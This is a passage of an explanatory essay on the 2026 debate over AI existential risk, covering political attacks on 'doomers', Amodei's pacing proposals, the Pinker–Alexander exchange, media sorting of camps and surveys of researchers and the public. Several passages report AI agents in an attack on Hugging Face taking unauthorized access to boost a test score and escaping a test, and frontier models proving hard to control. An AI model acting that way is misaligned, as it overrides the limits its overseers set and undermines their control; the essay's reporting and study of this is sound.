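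Basu (2026) noted in *I am the Hoax Buster*, titled after one of the posts, that Trump had put AI doom on the same list as the Russia investigation, climate change and his own impeachments. Trump's allies had made similar claims before him. David Sacks, his AI adviser, had been complaining of a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" since 2025. The week before, Sacks and his co-hosts on the podcast *All-In* had suggested that the alarm was a coordinated "psyop" timed for the elections.

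Other officials blamed effective altruism. A Pentagon account posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Defense Department, told Fox News that a deep-rooted and "pretty dystopian" ideology lay behind the push for AI safety, according to Scribner's *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (2026). Michael used "dystopian" to describe the pessimists' beliefs, though people had usually applied the word to their predictions.

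### China, money and motives

Behind the insults were four arguments, about China, cost, donors and the companies' own interests.

The argument about China is the most serious. If American companies slow down and Chinese ones don't, China may get the most powerful AI first. Amodei accepted this, which is why his plan ends with an international agreement. His own figures show how much depends on that agreement. Suppose American companies are eight months ahead. If they alone take an extra year, they will be four months behind, unless their Chinese rivals depend on copying them. An extra year or two is therefore safe only with China's cooperation or a much larger lead. The administration was open to some cooperation. Later that month, when China's president visited, the White House announced a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei applauded.

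Trump argued that slower AI would sacrifice a boom in construction and the stock market. Amodei's plan would let companies keep selling their existing models and building data centres to run them. But investors had paid for rapid progress, and Altman admitted that pacing AI development had a cost, though neither side estimated it.

The argument about donors has some basis too. Groups with links to effective altruism have paid for AI safety research for years, and Scribner cites a *Time* investigation that found deep ties to the movement among Anthropic's early staff and funders, although neither Amodei nor his sister Daniela, the company's president, has identified as an effective altruist. But in 2017 the movement's largest funder, then called Open Philanthropy, reportedly gave $30 million to OpenAI, one of the leading AI companies, which weakens the claim of a conspiracy against the industry.

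The last argument was that the companies would gain from the fear. Kobie mentions three possible motives: to promote Anthropic's shares, to regulate themselves, or to slow down their challengers. Trump, however, asked when the leaders of any industry had called for rules that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". The same rules can't both protect the big companies and bankrupt them. If Trump was right about the effect, the executives were asking for rules that would hurt them, which is a reason to think they were sincere.

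In October, the blogger Scott Alexander answered these charges in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026). He pointed out that academics with no company to promote were just as worried as the executives. He also showed that Amodei had been worried before he had anything to sell. In October 2013, when he did not work in technology, Amodei took part in a long discussion with Yudkowsky about how to prevent a disaster. In 2017, as an employee of OpenAI, he was already talking about an arms race between companies and hiring an adviser to work out how they might cooperate. This is good evidence that Amodei is sincere, but it doesn't answer Karpf, who had granted his sincerity and objected that sincere people also design rules that suit them.

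### A study of ten thousand posts

In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, published in the newsletter Model Republic, Tyler Johnston (2026) investigated the attacks on the pessimists. He used AI tools and keyword searches to collect more than 10,000 posts from X, identified dozens of accounts promoting the backlash, and sorted their posts into nine lines of attack. These included calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", linking AI safety to the "woke left", criticising METR, and arguing that existing liability law makes new regulation unnecessary. Johnston plotted how often the accounts used each line of attack and found that all nine had existed for a long time but rose sharply after Coxon resigned.

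Many of the most active accounts had ties to the AI industry or the White House. Johnston names Andreessen Horowitz, the *All-In* podcast, and the political groups Leading the Future, Innovation Council Action and Alliance for the Future. Leading the Future had started in August 2025 with more than $100 million promised by Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others. OpenAI's chief executive was calling for a slower pace while its president was funding a campaign against strict regulation. Johnston also found frequent posters with no known ties to the industry, and a few on the left who dismissed the warnings as hype.

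He concluded that the charge of running a paid campaign "fits the accusers just as much as it fits their targets". The study supports part of this by showing that people with money at stake were prominent in the backlash. It doesn't show what share of the criticism came from them, because Johnston picked accounts that were active critics rather than sampling everyone who disagreed with Coxon. The sudden rise doesn't prove coordination either, because any event that 173 million people may have seen would produce a burst of posts from both sides. Johnston did not run the same analysis on the pessimists' supporters.

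Johnston is not neutral. He founded the Midas Project, a non-profit that campaigns to hold AI companies to their safety promises, and OpenAI sent him a subpoena in 2025 during its legal fight with Musk. Few arguments in this debate have no donor behind them, and Johnston acknowledges that well-funded groups are also working hard to spread the warnings. Anthropic, for example, gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which backs candidates who favour rules for AI.

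### Pinker and Alexander

On 20 September Alexander, annoyed by posts in which Steven Pinker had dismissed fears about AI, challenged him to a public debate. Their quarrel became the best public exchange between a sceptic and a pessimist that autumn. Pinker, a Harvard psychologist who has written popular books on language, reason and human progress, had doubted stories of AI doom since at least 2018.

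In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) declined to debate. He thought that staged debates reward put-downs and "are a spectator sport, not an epistemic tool". He praised Alexander warmly but called most of the doomers' scenarios "preposterous", beginning with the paperclip maximiser, and asked him not to confuse an attack on an idea with an attack on a person. He denied Alexander's accusation that he had attacked people by spreading claims that pessimists were afraid only because they were men, or that nobody should trust them because of their "unconventional lifestyles".

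Alexander (2026) replied to Pinker on 6 October in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*. Pinker's first argument was that doomers treat intelligence as a single quantity that can rise from animals to humans to an all-knowing machine. He argued that any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and that it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment.

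Alexander said he needed only a much simpler claim, that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that later models will be more intelligent still, and that at some point they will pass humans. He added that the models that translate best also tend to write the best sonnets and make the best forecasts, often without special training, much as people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. He then reviewed Pinker's earlier predictions. In a 2022 argument with Alexander, Pinker had doubted that larger models would stop failing at questions such as how many trophies are on a table after someone adds one to two. GPT-4 soon answered such questions easily. In 2023 Pinker doubted that the technology would improve exponentially. By October 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations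 for fluid flow.

Alexander's argument was much stronger on this part. He conceded that progress must level off eventually, but nobody has given a good reason why it should do so just below the human level. His evidence doesn't show that intelligence is one thing, since each new model had more computing power and data, which would improve many skills at once. But his argument doesn't depend on that, because a machine that is better than people at enough separate tasks would worry him just as much.

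Pinker's remark about experiments is harder to answer. If developing a drug takes two years of thought and eight years of trials, a machine that thinks instantly still needs eight years. The same limit applies to factories and weapons. It hardly applies to software, where an agent can run an experiment in seconds, so Pinker's argument is less reassuring about hacking than about biology. The speed of software experiments may also be why the first serious incidents were hacks.

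Pinker replied at length on 23 November. *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026) opened with the ending of *AI 2027*, which Alexander had helped to write. In that ending, an AI covers the prairies with factories and solar panels, then kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. Pinker noted drily that *AI 2027* had named 2027 as the most likely year, which was then about six weeks away. But the passage he quoted puts the killing in mid-2030, so 2027 can't have been the forecast date for extinction, and he admitted that the authors' median estimates were later than 2027.

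Pinker also attacked Alexander's estimate that AI has between a one in five and a one in three chance of wiping out humanity. He called such numbers "moods with decimal points", a phrase that Robbins (2026) highlights in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a parody in which the novelist judges the contest. Pinker has a point, because nobody can check an estimate of extinction against a record of past extinctions. But a person who refuses to give a number still has to decide how much caution is justified, and that decision implies a rough probability.

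Pinker's other main question, as Shermer (2026) describes it in the podcast interview *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up*, was whether greater intelligence brings a desire for power. The attack on Hugging Face suggests that this may be the wrong question. The agents took unauthorized access because it was useful for the test, and a love of power isn't needed to explain that. However, they were pursuing a test score, not control of the world.

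Robbins noticed that the two men disagreed little about policy, even though one was a sceptic who called the doomers' scenarios preposterous and the other a pessimist who put the chance of extinction at one in four. Both thought AI was dangerous and wanted governments to regulate it, but neither wanted a ban.

### From the accord to December

On 29 September, two weeks after the "HOAX" posts, Trump and the companies signed the voluntary standards, titled the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to call all AI "Super Intelligence". The law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that the order left the legal definition of AI unchanged. But the order blurred a useful distinction between superintelligence and other AI. People who had called for a ban on superintelligence meant machines far more capable than any human, but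 under the government's new terminology they seemed to be calling for a ban on chatbots.

The accord recommended outside evaluators across the industry, similar to those in Amodei's first step. By November Amodei also wanted a law, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined one with five parts: compulsory risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside the companies, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and measures to pace the most advanced AI. He still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he believed people could build it safely. He wrote that Anthropic "would stop" if it came to believe otherwise.

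Many people did not believe him. On 18 November, the day before Anthropic sold its first shares to the public, the Center for AI Safety organised a statement that called it "not a safe AI company". The organisers complained that Anthropic warned about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and pointed out that in February it had dropped its promise to pause unilaterally if its models became too dangerous. According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the signatories ranged from safety researchers to accelerationists, and more than a thousand people had signed within a week. Max Tegmark and Pinker both signed. Accelerationists who were tired of Anthropic's warnings could sign alongside pessimists who thought it was building something deadly.

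Axios' *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) reported on 24 November that many employees of both companies no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest models. These models were far more powerful than anything on sale and had proved hard to control in internal tests. Some employees thought the problem could be fixed, and others wanted training to stop. "Many" is vague, and the July letter is better evidence of how many people were willing to give their names. But the employees' fear was more immediate than the one in the letter, because it was about models that already existed.

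The employees were also debating whether to keep such models for internal use only. Anthropic replied that keeping a model inside the company does not make it safe. The attack on Hugging Face that summer had shown this, since the agents responsible had escaped from a test. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases.

On 3 December the White House set dates for carrying out the accord. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. The minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until a month later. The companies will also hire their own auditors, an arrangement Karpf objected to in September.

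## How the press sorted people into camps, and what surveys show

Since the spring of 2023, journalists have published guides to the camps in the AI debate, usually just after a warning reached a wide audience. The guides differ on how many camps there are and who belongs in each. Surveys of AI researchers help explain the confusion, because many researchers expect AI to turn out well but also see a real chance that it will wipe out humanity.

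### The guides

Semafor published its guide three days after the pause letter became public. It sorted worries rather than people, and a reader could share all five: killer robots, lost jobs, bias, privacy and national security. Its two reporters disagreed about the killer robots. One thought that anyone who expected self-aware computers to take over soon would have to treat every other worry as secondary, though he saw no specific evidence that this would happen. The other traced the most extreme warnings to a small group of effective altruists and their rich donors, and complained that deepfake pornography, stolen artwork and the treatment of people who label data got little attention.

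In April 2023, *The Washington Post* published a guide that sorted people into four groups by what they believe about very capable AI, which ITPro Today reprinted as *Doomsday to Utopia* (2023). People in "AI safety" want systems to do what their programmers intend. "AGI believers" are excited about building a machine as capable as a person. "AI doomers" have concluded that a sufficiently powerful AI will wipe out human life. "AI ethicists" worry about biased systems and synthetic media, and many of them think that talk of an apocalypse helps companies sell their products. The *Post* called the groups fairly fluid and noted that doomers and safety researchers used the same online forums. But it listed the two separately, so someone who thought the danger was serious but solvable did not count as a doomer.

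Two months later, Fortune's *The A.I. safety debate isn't just polarized* (2023) described "at least three extremes": people trying to ward off doomsday; Marc Andreessen, who wanted to build AI as fast as possible; and Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, whose view was firmly negative.

That September, the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders argued in *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power*, on Schneier on Security, that readers could work out what people wanted from whether they talked about safety, ethics, or security and economics. They named the factions doomsayers, reformers and warriors, and said they agreed with the reformers. They put Sam Altman among the warriors because he wanted rules against criminals and terrorists that would also be expensive for his smaller competitors. His vocabulary could equally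 have made him a doomsayer, since he had signed the extinction statement four months earlier. Sorting people by motive means guessing what they want, which is easy to get wrong about people one disagrees with.

AFP's September 2026 guide, which eNCA published, divides people into doomers, accelerationists and a cautious middle, roughly by how fast they want AI companies to go.

| | Semafor, March 2023 | ITPro Today (*Washington Post*), April 2023 | Schneier on Security, September 2023 | eNCA (AFP), September 2026 |
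|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Groups** | Five kinds of worry | Four | Three | Three |
| **Test** | What the danger is | Beliefs about very capable AI | Vocabulary and motive | Speed and regulation |
| **Yudkowsky** | Killer robots | AI doomer | Not named | Doomer |
| **Hinton** | Not named | Not named | Doomsayer | Doomer |
| **Amodei** | Not named | Not named | Not named | Doomer |
| **Altman** | Quoted, not placed | AGI believer | Warrior | Cautious middle |
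| **Gebru** | Not named | AI ethicist | Reformer | Not named |
| **LeCun** | Not named | Not named | Not named | Accelerationist |

Altman is in a different group in each of the three guides that place him. His public statements changed over those years, but so did the criteria for sorting people. AFP lists LeCun with the accelerationists because he has spent years dismissing warnings of existential danger, but that does not mean he wants AI companies to hurry. He has long doubted that language models will lead to human-level AI, so he is closer to a calm sceptic.

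The word "doomer" also came to cover more people. The *Post* used it for those who were sure that a powerful AI would kill everyone. AFP's doomers include Dario Amodei, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark as well as Yudkowsky, so the group combines the *Post*'s doomers and safety people. AFP has no group for critics who focus on present harms, so its readers would not learn that some of the fiercest critics of the AI companies also reject the warnings of extinction.

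The American broadcaster NPR published its guide, *The AI safety debate is confusing* (McQue, 2026), eleven days after AFP's. It described a range of competing voices and ideologies rather than "a clash between two opposing sides". Its lead picture shows Timnit Gebru, Amodei, Hinton, David Sacks, Steve Bannon and the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li. Hinton and Bannon had both signed the 2025 call for a ban on superintelligence, though they probably agree on little else. A year earlier, NPR (2025) had simply reported that some "AI Doomers" wanted to hit the brakes.

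### What 2,778 AI researchers answered

For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 people who had recently published in six leading AI conferences and journals. The survey was the largest of its kind when it came out. It ran in the autumn of 2023, and 15% of the people contacted took part. The researchers asked respondents to assume that somebody will eventually build machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, and then to divide 100% probability among possible long-run results for humanity, from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

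Just over two-thirds of respondents (68.3%) thought good results more likely than bad ones, and Grace and her colleagues call these people net optimists. Of the net optimists, 48.4%, or about a third of all respondents, gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad result, such as human extinction. Among net pessimists, 58.6% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely *good* result. Overall, 57.8% of respondents gave an extremely bad result at least a 5% chance. More than half of that group were net optimists, whom a journalist could defend calling either doomers or boosters.

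Respondents' other answers don't fit the camps either. When Grace and her colleagues asked what pace of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 35% chose a slower pace, 38% a faster one and 27% the current one. So some people who saw a real chance of extinction did not want to slow down. Worries about nearer harms were even more common. 86% said false information such as deepfakes deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years, and 71% said the same about AI worsening economic inequality. About 70% wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority.

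More than half of the researchers asked nevertheless said that people's concerns about future risks from AI came "to a large extent" or "almost entirely" from misunderstandings of AI research. This is compatible with the researchers' own estimates, since people can worry about a real risk for mistaken reasons. It may also help explain why researchers who put the chance of extinction at 5% could still be irritated by newspaper stories about it.

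The 5% figure depends on how the question was worded. Grace and her colleagues randomly assigned each respondent one of three versions, all of which asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

| Cause in the question | Median | Mean | Respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 5% | 16.2% | 1,321 |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% | 655 |
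| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 10% | 19.4% | 661 |

Extinction through losing control of AI cannot be more likely than extinction from advances in AI generally, because it is only one of the ways those advances could cause extinction. Respondents still gave it a higher figure, presumably because a specific story is easier to imagine. The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very high probabilities. A reporter can therefore choose a figure as low as 5% or as high as 19% and quote the survey correctly. Wording can matter far more. Grace and her colleagues cite an earlier study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how the researchers asked. Estimates were much lower when the question included examples of other unlikely events and their odds.

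AI researchers are not especially good forecasters, as Grace and her colleagues admit. The respondents' combined forecast gave AI an even chance of solving long-standing mathematical problems, such as those with a Millennium Prize, within 27 years, or by about 2050. AI solved one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, by October 2026. The respondents also expected machines to be able to do every task by 2047 but every occupation only by 2116, although the two amount to almost the same thing. Because these mistakes are about when AI will be able to do things, they don't show whether the 5% is too high or too low, but they are a reason to treat it as a rough statement of unease.

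Katja Grace's group ran another survey in 2024. In July 2025, replying to a question in AlexChalk's (2025) forum post *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, she wrote that its results "should be out soon". In November 2026 researchers were still using the 2023 answers as their benchmark. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) compared them with the answers of 241 language models to the same question. Giving the models more time to reason barely changed their estimates. The models learned from human writing, including a great deal about the debate over AI risk, so their 10% is hardly an independent estimate.

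Estimates of existential risk from AI also depend on who is asked. At a public event on the subject at Harvard, the audience's average estimate before the speakers began was 50.5%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). That is three times the average among AI researchers on a similar question. People who attend a talk about extinction are probably more worried about it than people who don't.

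Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a survey in which three-quarters of the participants gave more than a 10% chance to extremely bad outcomes. The participants' median forecasts of AI's scores on tests related to AI research turned out mostly right. Predicting test scores a year ahead is much easier than predicting the fate of humanity, but the result counts against the idea that people fear AI only because they overestimate its progress.

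### Tools or agents

Grace and her colleagues measured what researchers believed but not why they disagreed, which Field (2025) examined in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* Field emailed 1,090 people with training or experience in machine learning, and 111 took part, most of them academics. They rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and the table gives the results for five of them.

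| Statement | Agreed | Safety researchers (mean) | Academics (mean) | Industry (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
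| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Field found two clusters of belief. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to say that the risks were overstated and that we could always switch off a bad system. Those who saw it as an uncontrollable agent expected it to develop a drive to preserve itself, and wanted researchers to worry about catastrophe. The difference resembles the old argument between Arthur Samuel and Norbert Wiener.

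These are clusters of opinions, however, and they do not divide the experts neatly into two camps. Field linked two opinions if the correlation between them was at least 0.25, and at that level one opinion accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other. The experts also did not split between the extremes on any of the nine statements. The standard deviation, a measure of spread, was between 1.0 and 1.3 for each statement, which is less than if the answers had been spread evenly over the five options. It would have been 2 if half the experts had strongly agreed and half had strongly disagreed. At least a fifth of the experts must have held opinions from both clusters, since 77% agreed that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that such risks are overstated.

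Field also tested the experts' knowledge of concepts including instrumental convergence. This is the technical name for the second step in the classic argument for catastrophe, that most goals give a machine reasons to gain resources and avoid being switched off. Field writes in the paper's summary that only 21% of the experts had heard of it, but the detailed results show that 21% knew it well or fairly well, and that 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name.

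Experts who knew AI safety concepts were more worried. Among those familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising systems more capable than people), 15% agreed that we can always turn a bad AI off, compared with 41% of the others. Field suggests that some scepticism about AI risk may come from not knowing the safety research.

That is possible, but people who are already worried also have more reason to read about the subject, which would produce the same pattern. The numbers are also small, with at most about 25 of the experts knowing scalable oversight well or fairly well. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a Cambridge fellowship that also paid for the study. The most worried participants knew slightly less than the others about ordinary machine learning, so a sceptic could argue that their worry comes from knowing less about that field.

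Field's study included an experiment that might have separated these explanations. Each participant read one of four passages, chosen at random, and rated the statements again. The passages were Stuart Russell's case for taking the risk seriously, an excerpt from Bill Joy's *Wired* essay, a vivid account of AI in the near future, and an ordinary news article about AI that did not mention extinction. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but too little to rule out chance. If ignorance were the main cause of scepticism, one might expect a good explanation to change opinions more. But each passage took less than five minutes to read, and only 87 people got past this part of the survey.

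### Eight weeks of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute gave people much longer to persuade each other. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 22 people in April and May 2023. Eleven were sceptics, nine of them "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events. The other eleven were worried specialists recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, and by other people in effective altruism.

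For eight weeks the sceptics and the worried participants read background material, wrote forecasts and argued online and on video calls. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the typical worried participant 31. They estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Rosenberg and colleagues defined such a catastrophe as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a tiny world economy. This definition excludes a future in which billions of people live under the control of machines, which Grace and her colleagues would have counted.

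| Median estimate | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Worried participants | 25% | 20% |

Six worried participants lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed this to politicians and the public beginning to pay attention to AI after the release of GPT-4, so even the small movement in estimates was not mostly due to argument. The two groups understood each other, since each could summarise the other's case well.

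Rosenberg and colleagues then looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change people's minds. For example, a sceptic might put the risk at 1% and the chance of some alarming discovery by 2030 at 20%. The discovery would raise her estimate of the risk to 3.4%, and its absence would lower it to 0.4%. One of the best cruxes was whether METR, the group that later investigated the attack on Hugging Face, or a similar organisation would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. But learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

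Some of the disagreement was about how to reason. Worried participants gave weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, while sceptics mostly distrusted them and wanted demonstrations. Sceptics also started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, whereas worried participants started from the extinction of large animals on most continents after humans, a cleverer species, arrived. Yet both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI would surpass people at nearly all economically useful mental work by 2100. When they considered the next thousand years and a wider range of disasters, including a collapse in population or well-being, sceptics put the chance of one at 30% and worried participants at 40%.

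The sceptics also saw a danger, but mainly thought it would take much longer to arrive. The typical worried participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force deciding what happens in the world in 2045, while the typical sceptic said 2450. One sceptic wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another thought that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity should lead to the same policy as a 25% chance, because both were far too high.

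The researchers chose the study's 22 participants because they disagreed, so the results can't show how common either view is. The study is better evidence about persuasion. Its participants were able, patient and attentive to each other, yet they hardly changed their views, so it would be surprising if posts on X were much more persuasive. For both groups, one of the most informative questions was whether their own peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is most likely because a change of mind among trusted peers would be a sign of important news, though loyalty to one's own side could also be involved.

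The attack on Hugging Face in 2026 has since supplied part of the demonstration the sceptics wanted. Forecasters expected serious harm even before the attack became public. In May and June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a larger panel how likely it was that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert said 62% and the median superforecaster 70%, according to the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. Here the superforecasters were the more pessimistic group. People who think extinction very unlikely can still expect AI to cause great harm.

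### What the public worries about

Most people haven't joined a camp, and polls about extinction give very different impressions depending on the question. In April 2023, days after the pause letter, the polling company YouGov asked Americans how concerned they were that AI would cause the end of the human race on Earth. Forty-six per cent were very or somewhat concerned. That same month, the research group Rethink Priorities asked Americans which of several threats was most likely to cause human extinction. Only 4% chose AI, while 42% chose nuclear war. The two results are compatible, because someone can be concerned about AI and still think nuclear war is more likely to cause extinction. But a newspaper could report that nearly half of Americans feared an AI apocalypse or that hardly any thought AI was the greatest danger, depending on which poll it cited.

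More people want AI to slow down than worry about extinction. In July 2023 a poll for the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for stricter rules, found that 72% of American voters preferred to slow AI development and 8% to speed it up. A 2025 poll by the Future of Life Institute found that 64% of American adults thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe, or that nobody should ever develop it. Both groups wanted results like these, and their questions did not ask people to give anything up. Respondents might answer differently if slower AI meant a later cure for their illness or a smaller pension.

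Still, the public and the researchers seem to disagree widely about how fast AI should develop. The researchers in the 2023 survey split almost evenly between wanting slower and faster progress. Some of the difference probably comes from the wording, since the researchers could choose the current pace. Some may come from self-interest, because researchers' careers depend on progress in AI, while other people mostly hear that it may take their jobs.

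### What frightening headlines do

Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz, the Microsoft researcher who had co-chaired the sceptical panel of 2009, analysed thirty years of *New York Times* articles, up to 2016. They found that discussion of AI was consistently more optimistic than pessimistic, though worries about losing control of it grew in the later years.

After ChatGPT was released, critics complained that too much doom in the news was crowding out everything else. In June 2023 an editorial in the journal *Nature* told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, an article about how societies should assess risks, disputes the editorial and quotes its conclusion that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". People who call doom hype often make the same complaint, and researchers can test at least the part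 about ordinary readers.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group saw five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second saw headlines about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third saw headlines about AI's benefits, and the fourth saw no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that the style would be the same across groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were in the next ten years, and how much they would matter.

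People who read headlines about existential threats rated AI as slightly more capable of causing an existential catastrophe than people who saw no headlines did. The difference on a five-point scale was 0.28 points in the February experiment and 0.25 in June. The headlines did not make people less worried about AI's ability to cause immediate harm. Their rating for that rose by 0.18 points in February and by less in June, when the rise could have been chance. In every group, people thought immediate harm was more likely than an existential catastrophe, and that AI was more capable of causing it.

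One result did favour the critics. In the May experiment, people who had read about existential threats rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This drop passed the usual 5% threshold before correction, but Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and three or four of those would be expected to pass by chance even if the headlines had no effect. After they corrected for this, the result fell just short of the threshold. When they repeated the measurement in June with 4,800 new participants, the drop disappeared.

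This is good evidence against the simplest form of the complaint, that hearing about extinction makes readers stop caring about bias. It is weaker evidence about the effects of months of coverage, because participants saw only five headlines and answered at once. Participants could also rate every danger highly, whereas an editor has to choose what goes on the front page.

None of these studies tested how people respond to the word "doomer". Field mentions it as an example of name-calling in an increasingly tribal debate, but did not ask the experts about it. Hoes and Gilardi varied the topics of the headlines but not what they called the people giving the warnings. Researchers could easily test the label by showing everyone the same warning, telling half of them that it came from an AI researcher and the other half that it came from an AI doomer, and asking how much they believed it.
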